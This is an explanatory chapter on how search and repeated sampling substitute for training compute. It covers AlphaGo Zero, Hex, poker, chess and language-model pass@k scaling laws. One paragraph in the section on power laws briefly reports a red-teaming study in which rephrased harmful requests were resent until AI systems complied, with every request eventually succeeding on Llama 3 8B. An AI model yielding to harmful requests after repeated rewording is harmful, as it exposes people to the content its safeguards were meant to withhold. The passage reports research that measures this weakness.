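After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first day of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

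Silver and colleagues trained a second version, with a larger network, for 40 days. They entered it in a tournament twice, once with five seconds of search per move and once without search, where it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
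| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the network's rating. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable for gaps that large. Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. Two years of improvements in training had replaced nearly all of the earlier program's search.

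AlphaGo Zero also evaluated far fewer positions per second than Deep Blue. It ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, which is about 4,000 positions a second, or one for every 50,000 that Deep Blue examined. In terms of the budget formula, its designers accepted far more computation per evaluation in return for needing far fewer evaluations.

### Jones's experiments on Hex

The tournament shows what search added to one network. Measuring how much training a given amount of search can replace requires varying both, which would be very expensive with programs the size of AlphaGo Zero. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, varied both using a small game, Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so he could make the problem harder in even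 steps by enlarging the board.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single layer with one unit to eight layers of 1,024 units, and he saved about 2,800 copies during training. On each board size, he played every copy against every other copy 1,024 times, for a total of about 700 million games. He used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, as the top of the scale of playing strength. Training took about 500 hours of graphics-processor time.

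For each amount of training computation, he then took the strongest model that could be trained with it. The results follow a simple pattern.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| 10 times the training computation | about 500 Elo points |
| One size up (8×8 to 9×9, say) | 7 times the computation for perfect play |
| One size up | 4 times the computation to do better than random moves |
| One size up | 500 more Elo points between random and perfect play |

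The gain of 500 points applies between two plateaus. Below a certain amount of compute the models play at random, and at the top they reach perfect play.

A sevenfold increase per size adds up to a factor of about 118,000 between the smallest board and the largest. The candidate space grows far faster. A 9×9 board has 17 more cells than an 8×8 board, which gives it about 129 million times as many arrangements of stones, because each cell can be empty, black or white (though many of these arrangements cannot occur in a game). A network can apply what it learned in one position to similar ones, which an exhaustive search cannot do.

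Jones's result is less certain than a proof. "Perfect" here means that the best models played about as well as MoHex over 128 games, so they could still have a losing line that no opponent found. The proofs for checkers and Othello cover every reply an opponent could make.

Performance improved smoothly, with no sudden jumps as the computation or the board grew. The curves from small boards predicted those from larger ones, and the prediction error fell exponentially as Jones added boards to the fit. For a problem that behaves this way, a developer can use small experiments on easy versions to estimate how much computation a hard version needs.

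### Fifteen times less search

All these models searched 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board between 1 and 512 positions. With ten times as much training, a program needed about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same Elo. Search can't be reduced below one position, at which point the network plays without looking ahead. A program that starts at 64 positions reaches that limit with about 34 times as much training.

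The result surprised Jones at first, because a training run uses vastly more computation than choosing one move. Multiplying the training by ten therefore adds an enormous amount of computation, while dividing the search for a single move by 15 saves very little. His explanation is that search has to find a good answer for only one position, but training has to improve the answers across the whole distribution of positions that might come up. Most of that training has no bearing on the move at hand and is useful only when other positions come up.

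He also offers a toy model, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws A numbers and the other B, each of the A + B numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability

A / (A + B).

Jones found that in Hex, a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. He suggests that each model might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and that the player who picks the better strategy wins. A player with twice the computation would then win two games in three, close to the result in Hex, and training would resemble best-of-N. Jones says the match may be a coincidence, and other games give reason for caution.

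### When a larger training run pays for itself

Jones's exchange rate gives a break-even point like the one for guessing passwords. If training costs T and the search on each of N problems costs s, the total is T + Ns. Ten times the training needs a fifteenth of the search for the same quality of play, so the alternative costs 10T + Ns/15. The larger training run is cheaper when

10T + Ns/15 < T + Ns
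9T < (14/15) × Ns
N > 9.6 × T/s.

As an example, take a search that costs a millionth of the smaller training run. The costs below are in multiples of T.

| Problems | Smaller run, more search | Larger run, less search |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| 9.6 million | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 100 million | 101 | 16.7 |

The exact rate at which training can replace search hardly affects the break-even point, which depends mostly on the ratio of T to s. Even if ten times the training eliminated search, the developer would still have to recover the extra 9T, so N would have to exceed 9 × T/s. If the extra training only halved the search, N would have to exceed 18 × T/s.

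For Hex that ratio is large. Jones used up to about 10^17 operations for training on the 9×9 board, and a network big enough for perfect play there needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position. Suppose one network is trained with all 10^17 operations and searches 64 positions per move, while another is trained with a tenth as many operations and searches 15 times as many positions. The first uses less computation in total only after about 200 million moves, or at least five million games. A company that runs a popular game server might reach that number, but someone preparing for one match would use less computation by searching more.

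The same assumptions give a rule for dividing computation between training and search. If ten times as much training cuts search by a factor of 15, the search computation per problem, s, is proportional to T^−1.18, where T is the training computation, because log 15 / log 10 is about 1.18. For N problems, the total computation is T + Ns, and setting its derivative to zero gives T = 1.18 × Ns. The plan that reaches a given quality with the least computation therefore puts about 54% into training and the rest into all the searches combined, provided that the rate holds over the whole range.

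*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that running a language model once takes roughly the square root of the computation used to train it, with a good deal of variation between models. If the computation used for search follows that rule, T/s also grows as the square root of T. A training run a hundred times larger then needs ten times as many problems to justify a further tenfold increase.

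### Does the rate hold elsewhere?

In their work for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson also repeated Jones's Hex analysis and found that the rate at which training and search replace each other changes with the strength of play. Among weak players, cutting training to a tenth had to be offset by about 40 times the search. Among strong ones, 40 times the training replaced only about 13 times the search. Close to perfect play, larger networks alone could not get within 500 Elo points of the top, so more training could no longer replace search. Jones's figure of 15 is best read as an average over the middle range of playing strength.

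Other games differ more in how much strength computation buys. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They express the return as an exponent α. A player with k times its opponent's training computation wins with probability

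1 / (1 + k^−α),

and tenfold computation adds 400 × α Elo points. Jones's toy model implies an α of exactly 1.

| | α | Elo points from 10 times the computation | Win rate with twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | 71% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

Pentago has up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most seven, yet their exponents are the same. Hex has a different exponent, and Neumann and Gros do not know why. The cause may be the game or the networks, since they kept the number of layers fixed and Jones did not. They also deliberately left most training settings untuned. The toy model fits neither set of results exactly, and the difference between the rates matters for forecasts. If Go followed the Hex rate, AlphaGo Zero's network would need about 18,000 times its training to gain the 2,130 points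 that search provided, compared with several billion times at the Connect Four rate.

Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows with training computation, by a factor of about four for each tenfold increase. By that trend, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the computation used to train them. But a smaller network runs faster, which leaves time to search more positions. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four player the same computation per move, performance improved with network size up to a point, then declined because the largest networks left too little computation for simulations. The best network size increased with the computation allowed per move.

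A bigger network does not always help even without such a limit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and in Oware, an African board game of sowing and capturing, strength rose with network size and then abruptly fell. Oware players with other training settings did better, so perfect play was not the limit. The likely cause is the mix of positions in training. AlphaZero learns common positions best, and in most games these are the openings, which matter because they shape the rest of the game. But games of checkers and Oware tend to converge on a small set of endings, so unimportant late positions are also common. The larger networks judged these late positions better and the important early ones worse.

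This fits Jones's account of what training has to do. Training divides computation among positions roughly according to how often they occur, while search uses all of its computation on the position on the board. Search should therefore help most in rare positions, because few of them appear in training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a rate close to Jones's for language models. A model with a tenth of the training computation needed about 14 times as many tokens to get the same score on the GPQA Diamond science questions. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* adds that trading training for inference works only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

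### Search in poker

Poker gives the most extreme estimate of what search is worth, but it is also harder to search because the players cannot see each other's cards. A bluff works only if the player would sometimes make the same bet with a strong hand, so the right move in one situation depends on what the player would do in others. A program that solves the current situation in isolation can produce a strategy that a careful opponent learns to exploit.

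Libratus was the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with about 10^161 decision points. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes its two main stages. Before the match, Libratus computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands and bets together. During play, it built a more detailed model of the situation it had reached and solved that in real time, with constraints to keep the solution consistent with the blueprint. In January 2017 it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands. Training took about three million processor-hours and cost around $100,000, and the program ran on 1,200 processor cores.

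Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, later measured how much search helps in poker. He scores a strategy by how much a perfect opponent could win from it on average. On his chart, increasing the number of parameters a hundredfold cut that loss by about half, while adding search cut it by a factor of seven. He estimated that a model would have to be about 100,000 times larger to match the search through size alone. A sevenfold cut is slightly under three halvings, which at a hundredfold each come to about 400,000, so his estimate is the right order of magnitude for the trend. Brown (2024), in *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, also credits search and planning with a key role in the advances in Go and in the negotiation game Diplomacy.

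Brown's 100,000 and Jones's 15 measure different things. Jones reduced the amount of search step by step, while Brown compared some search with none and extrapolated far beyond the largest model he had built. The structure of poker also favors search. A blueprint that treated every hand and bet size in full detail would have to do so for every situation in the game, while a live search has to do so for only one. This is a clear example of Jones's distinction between one position and the whole distribution.

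Better search methods soon reduced the computing power the whole system needed. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a program that stops its search partway through a poker hand. At the stopping point, the opponent may choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, so the program must find a play that holds up against all of them. With four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, it beat two earlier top programs. That level of play had previously required a supercomputer. Pluribus, which beat 15 professionals at six-player poker in 2019, also searched only a limited distance ahead. It cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 cores.

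### Grandmaster chess without search during play

If training can replace search, a large enough network might play well with no search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, which they trained networks to predict. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

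The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It was weaker against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament among chess programs with and without search, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero.

| Program | Search during play | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
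| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, values only | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
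| Stockfish | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so memorization cannot explain this result. But its rating was 412 Elo points below that of the Stockfish version that produced its training data, which means it would score about one-twelfth of the available points in games between them. Adding search to the AlphaZero and Leela networks raised each one's rating by at least 440 Elo points.

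The two versions of Stockfish spent about the same time on each position, because a typical position has around 30 legal moves. One divided that time evenly among the moves, while the other could concentrate on the best ones, and this added 224 points. How a program distributes its search can evidently matter as much as a large increase in speed.

The network still depends on search, because it was trained on estimates that Stockfish produced by searching. Producing them took 8,864 days of computation, or about 24 years on one processor. Training compressed the results into the network's weights in a form that carries over to new positions, so at every move the network reuses the results of search done before the game. Ruoss and colleagues call this amortized planning, by analogy with a cost that a business spreads over many years.

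The break-even calculation applies here too, with T including the computation used for the estimates. In 8,864 days, Stockfish could have chosen about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, playing 636 points better than the transformer. The experiment was not meant to save computation, and Ruoss and colleagues describe their models as impractically slow for computer tournaments.

The AlphaZero and Leela networks also owe their strength to earlier search, since both learned from self-play. Neumann and Gros ran their network about 2,000 times to produce training games for each time they ran it to learn from them, so nearly all the training compute went to search. Showing that strong play is possible without search would require a network that never learned from search. GPT-3.5, a language model that learned chess from text, comes closer, but it reached a rating of only 1755 against programs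 on Lichess. The game records it learned from also contain the results of search, since human players look ahead.

A network might also do some search internally, working through possible replies from one layer to the next. Ruoss and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and found that a network with eight layers solved 79.5% of the puzzles, compared with 54.7% for one with two layers. Going beyond 16 layers brought no further improvement. These results are compatible with internal search, but deeper networks are also better at many tasks that don't require looking ahead.

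Because the transformer relies on stored judgments instead of search, it can fail to finish a won game. It may rate several moves at close to a 100% chance of winning and switch between plans without ever delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five all looked like certain wins, so their player did use some search.

It is also unclear whether a larger network would close the gap to Stockfish. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised the network's rating by 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. Since the network learns to copy Stockfish's evaluations, it is unlikely to become much stronger than Stockfish however large it gets. AlphaGo Zero's training avoids this limit because each improved network guides new searches, which find better moves for the next network to imitate.

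## Drawing many attempts from a trained model

The chess transformer plays the move it rates best, and most people similarly take a language model's first answer. The simplest way to add search is to ask the model the same question again. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so every run is essentially the same and repeating the question is pointless. Higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely to be picked.

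Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a given problem. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a 90% chance of a correct attempt, (1 − p)^k has to fall to 0.1, which takes log 0.1 / log(1 − p) attempts. That is 22 attempts if p is 0.1 and about 23,000 if p is 0.0001. When p is small the number is close to 2.3/p, so a problem that is ten times less likely to yield to one attempt needs ten times as many. (Under the PUCT rule in Go, a move with a tenth of the probability could wait a hundred times as long for its first trial.)

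Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers generate N attempts, count the C correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts would contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

If two attempts out of ten are correct, 196 of the 252 possible sets of five contain at least one correct attempt, which gives a pass@5 of 78%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. The counting method works only up to k = N, so values for larger k have to be forecast.

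### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how much repeated sampling helps. (This is Bradley Brown, not the Noam Brown who built Libratus.) They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct, on five sets of problems: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), formal proofs in the language Lean, programming contests (CodeContests), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite and up to 10,000 on the others.

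| Problems | Model | Coverage with fewer attempts | Coverage with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% with 100 | 98.4% with 10,000 |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of the problems, using two stronger models together. On software, contest problems and formal proofs, a program can check each attempt, so any problem with at least one correct attempt counts as solved. For the word problems, coverage is only an upper limit on the share solved, because someone still has to pick out the correct answer.

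In most cases coverage followed the law

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the problems. Fitting it to the two SWE-bench Lite figures alone gives a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. That version predicts 27% for five attempts, and the team measured 29.6%. On a logarithmic axis the curve is S-shaped with a long, nearly straight middle, which is why people often describe the return as a fixed gain for each tenfold increase. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive the same straight-line pattern from a model of reasoning as a random walk through a network of skills. The law is looser than those for training, and the Lean proofs fit it badly.

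Several attempts from a cheap model can also cost less than one from an expensive model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 on all of SWE-bench Lite. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. With equal computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 70-billion one on both sets of word problems and on the proofs, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

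These scores are out of date because newer models have replaced every model in the study, and developers went on to report their results mostly on SWE-bench Verified instead of the Lite version. The tests were also unreliable on 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, where they gave inconsistent results for the same repair. This matters more with 250 attempts because each one is another chance to pass by luck, but Brown and colleagues found similar results when they excluded those problems. The study's data are still useful because other researchers can check their forecasts against the 10,000 recorded attempts per problem.

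### Why the average falls so slowly

By the formula for pass@k, failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially. Ten more attempts always multiply it by the same factor. Yet the law fitted to whole sets of problems is a power law, which falls far more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. (Rylan Schaeffer led this work, and Jonathan Schaeffer the checkers proof.)

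The answer is that problems differ widely in difficulty. The table gives the expected number still unsolved from a hypothetical set of 1,000 problems, of which 900 have a p of 0.1, 90 have 0.01, nine have 0.001 and one has 0.0001.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Total unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 314 | 81 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 405 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 33 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 42 |
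| 1,000 | 0 | 0.004 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The values in each column drop to near zero once the number of attempts passes 1/p. The total follows a power law with b = 1, falling only about tenfold for each tenfold increase in attempts, because as each group drops out, a harder one still contributes.

The general derivation takes four steps.

1. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across problems, so that the average failure after k attempts is ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.
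2. For large k only problems with a very small p are still unsolved. There (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and by assumption f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) for some constant C.
3. Substituting u = kp turns the integral into C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du.
4. The remaining integral no longer contains k. It is the gamma function Γ(b), so average failure is approximately C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

When the average failure rate is small, it nearly equals −log(coverage), the quantity in the law that Brown and colleagues fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, if the average failure rate follows such a power law, the density of problems near p = 0 must scale as p^(b−1), where p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. A small b means that many problems have a p very close to zero. Halving the number of unsolved problems takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts,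 which is twice as many for b = 1 and 32 times as many for b = 0.2.

The explanation also covers Llama 3 8B, an exception to the power law. Researchers sent AI systems varied versions of harmful requests until one got through. As attempts increased, the failure rate followed a power law for most systems but fell faster for Llama 3 8B. Every request eventually worked on that model, so no nearly impossible requests slowed the fall in its average failure rate.

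The average success rate is therefore a poor basis for predicting coverage. In the table it is 9%, and putting that into the formula for pass@k would leave 0.07 problems unsolved after 100 attempts instead of 42. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using the average always overestimates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports on a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, includes a small example. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs. If the problems were equally difficult, the two runs together would be expected to solve about 11 different problems, but they solved eight because four were solved in both runs.

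The reason difficulty has this shape is less clear. *DecompRL* (2026) points out that under the fitted law, the logarithm of 1/p follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. A problem might require several things of a model and be as hard as the hardest of them. This is an interpretation of the curve, and other distributions that behave the same way near zero would produce the same power law.

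### What the model puts within reach

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible texts of 200 tokens, about the length of a short program. A model that gives each of them some probability would, with unlimited attempts, solve every problem that has a correct answer of that length. With k attempts, it is likely to solve only the problems on which its correct answers have a combined probability of roughly 1/k or more. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that threshold by a factor of ten, while better training can raise the probability of a correct answer by a much larger factor.

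Brown and colleagues found that coverage curves within a family of models had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in their position along the logarithmic axis. When the chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is small, the chance that all k attempts fail is about e^(−kp), which depends only on the product of k and p. If a better model multiplied every p by ten, its coverage with k attempts would match the weaker model's coverage with 10k, so the curve would shift without changing shape.

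Such a shift can't help where p is practically zero. One of the smallest Pythia models reached 57% on MATH, but none of the eight solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, probably because they were trained on less code. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that GPT-5's coverage of that benchmark would level off below 50% however many attempts it made. As a check, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, and it solved none of them. Those 1,000 failures put the average p on the ten problems below about 0.3%.

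New models then solved problems that repeated runs of earlier models had not. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, models had solved 13 of the 48 Tier 4 problems across all recorded runs. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, including four that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in one run, which the standard version needed ten runs to match. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved one problem that no model had solved before.

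A ceiling on coverage therefore applies only to one frozen model, and the next model may exceed it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the newer models also spend different amounts of computation on each attempt and may use web search. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved its new problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or mostly increases the frequency of solutions it could already produce.

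Any score of this kind depends on how many attempts the system gets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system has to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

### Repeated mistakes

A model often repeats the same mistake across attempts. Suppose it can take two approaches to a problem, and 999 times in 1,000 it chooses one that never works. The other works half the time. Each attempt then has a 0.0005 chance of success, and the model needs about 4,600 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer can make the model split its attempts evenly between the two approaches, the chance per attempt rises to 0.25 and about eight attempts are enough.

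The temperature setting was the only source of variety in *Large Language Monkeys*. Raising it makes the attempts more varied but also adds errors to good ones. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, also varied the descriptive tags attached to each problem, and it kept improving up to a million attempts per problem. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) increases variety more directly, by penalizing attempts for resembling one another. It tests this on diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it at once, and coverage rose more steeply over the 16 attempts tested than with ordinary sampling. *UpSkill* (2026) trains a model to produce distinct kinds of answer and argues that making attempts less dependent on one another matters as much as making each one more accurate.

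A model can repeat mistakes on a problem even when its attempts are independent, though people often describe repeated mistakes as correlated attempts. If a model fails once, it will probably fail again, because the problem is likely to be a hard one. The attempts can still be independent once we fix p, the model's chance of solving that problem in one attempt, and the formula for pass@k then holds exactly. Bay and Yearick found that the remaining dependence between attempts at the same problem was close to zero. In ordinary sampling, then, a tendency to repeat one mistake mostly shows up as a low p. Methods that promote variety help by changing the generator.

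Correlation does limit how much attempts reveal about a model's average score. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey statistics, in which n attempts at each problem are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. For ρ = 0.1 the value can never exceed ten, so a researcher who wants a more precise average should add problems instead of attempts. This ceiling does not apply to coverage, which continues to rise as long as some unsolved problem has a p above zero.

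### Forecasting from a small sample

Making ten thousand attempts at every problem takes a lot of computing power, so researchers try to predict coverage from fewer. The usual method measures pass@k for small k and extends a line fitted on logarithmic axes. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show why this method goes wrong. The fitted points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are more precise than others. The power law that the line assumes may also appear only at values of k larger than those measured. Some fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

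Estimating the distribution of p and calculating coverage from it makes more sense, because the tail of difficult problems sets the exponent. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues used this method to cut the relative error about tenfold. The same reduction would otherwise have taken 100 to 10,000 times as much computation. Kazdan and colleagues refined the method by assuming that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fitting it directly to the counts of successes. They also made each new attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, because whether an easy problem has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 makes almost no difference to coverage at large k. When tested against the recorded 10,000 attempts per problem, their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

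*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) saves computation by dropping each problem once an attempt solves it. If the original density of difficulties followed a power law near zero, the difficulties of the remaining problems approach a beta distribution after several rounds. The method can then estimate that power law's exponent from how quickly new solutions arrive, without fully measuring pass@k.

All these forecasts depend on an assumption about problems for which the sample provides little evidence. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that with n attempts per problem, the counts of successes determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n across the problems, where p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. The failure rate after a larger number of attempts, k, also depends on higher powers, up to p^k. Two sets of problems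 can therefore give identical results at 64 attempts even if one follows a power law beyond that point and the other an exponential. Testing more problems at 64 attempts each would not distinguish them.

Singh and Singh applied this to the *Large Language Monkeys* data. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, along with the full range of values compatible with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per problem.

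| Problems and model | Estimate from 10,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

Sixteen attempts leave the second figure uncertain by a factor of more than 2,600, because problems with a p between about 1/1,000 and 1/16 often go unsolved in 16 attempts but are usually solved in 1,000. Sixty-four attempts remove nearly all of this uncertainty in all four cases, but these ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, and real benchmarks have a hundred or so. The beta distribution did reasonably well on three of the sets, where it overestimated failure somewhat. On GSM8K it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% instead of about 0.2%,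 because that set contains one very hard problem among many easy ones, and no beta distribution fits that mix.

Very small success rates are hard to measure even with 10,000 attempts. Estimating a success rate of 0.0001 to within about 10% takes around 100 successes, or a million attempts. Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. After 10,000 failures on a problem, the success rate could still be 0.0003 or one in a billion. At the higher rate, another 10,000 attempts would very probably produce a success. The evaluator may also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions known to be correct. On GSM8K, the only problem on which Llama-3-70B was never marked correct had a wrong answer in the key.

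### Predicting the best score

Many tasks have no simple pass or fail, so the evaluator scores each candidate instead. The gain from best-of-N then depends on the generator's highest scores. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N is μ + σ × E(N). Each tenfold increase in N raises E(N) by less than the one before, from 1.54 for ten candidates to 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand and 3.85 for ten thousand.

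Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found that scores for a small Llama model's answers were lopsided overall but close to normally distributed at the top. Their method draws a modest number of candidates m, keeps only the highest-scoring ones, fits a normal distribution to that tail, and uses the formula above to predict the best of N. If the tail is normal, the main part of the error grows with √(log N / m), so raising N from a thousand to a million with m fixed increases it by only about 40%. Like forecasts of coverage, the prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, because m candidates cannot show how scores are distributed far above the best one drawn.

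The forecast can also direct a search. Li and colleagues generate several partial answers, complete each a few times, and use the rest of the budget on the one with the highest predicted maximum, which may not have the best average. For example, if completions of one partial answer score −1 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and completions of another average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected best of 100 completions is 4.0 for the first and 2.5 for the second.

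Choosing the highest-scoring answer from many attempts helps only if the scores reflect quality. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) measures how closely a learned evaluator's scores track the real quality of the answers, and uses this in a formula that predicts the quality of the selected answer. Across 15 combinations of task and evaluator, with up to 30 candidates, the predictions had an average error of 2.9%. The formula fit worst in two cases where the scores had almost no relation to quality, and where drawing more candidates led to almost no improvement.

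## Choosing among the candidates

A system that has generated a thousand candidates usually has to submit one of them. If it submits that candidate unchanged, the share of problems it solves is

final success = coverage × conversion,

where conversion is the chance of submitting a correct candidate when there is one. The gap between coverage and final success can be wide. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at the recorded attempts of Llama-3-8B on the MATH problems, where coverage reaches 98%. Submitting the most common answer solved only about 43% of them, so conversion was about 44%. More attempts could add two percentage points at most, while a perfect choice among the existing ones would add 55.

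### Evaluators from most to least reliable

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs. It may run out of time on a valid one, but then the system can generate another proof. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the problem people meant to solve.

Software tests run a program on a limited set of inputs, so a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a task in which a program must return the positive numbers in a list. One wrong program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the tests contained no decimals.

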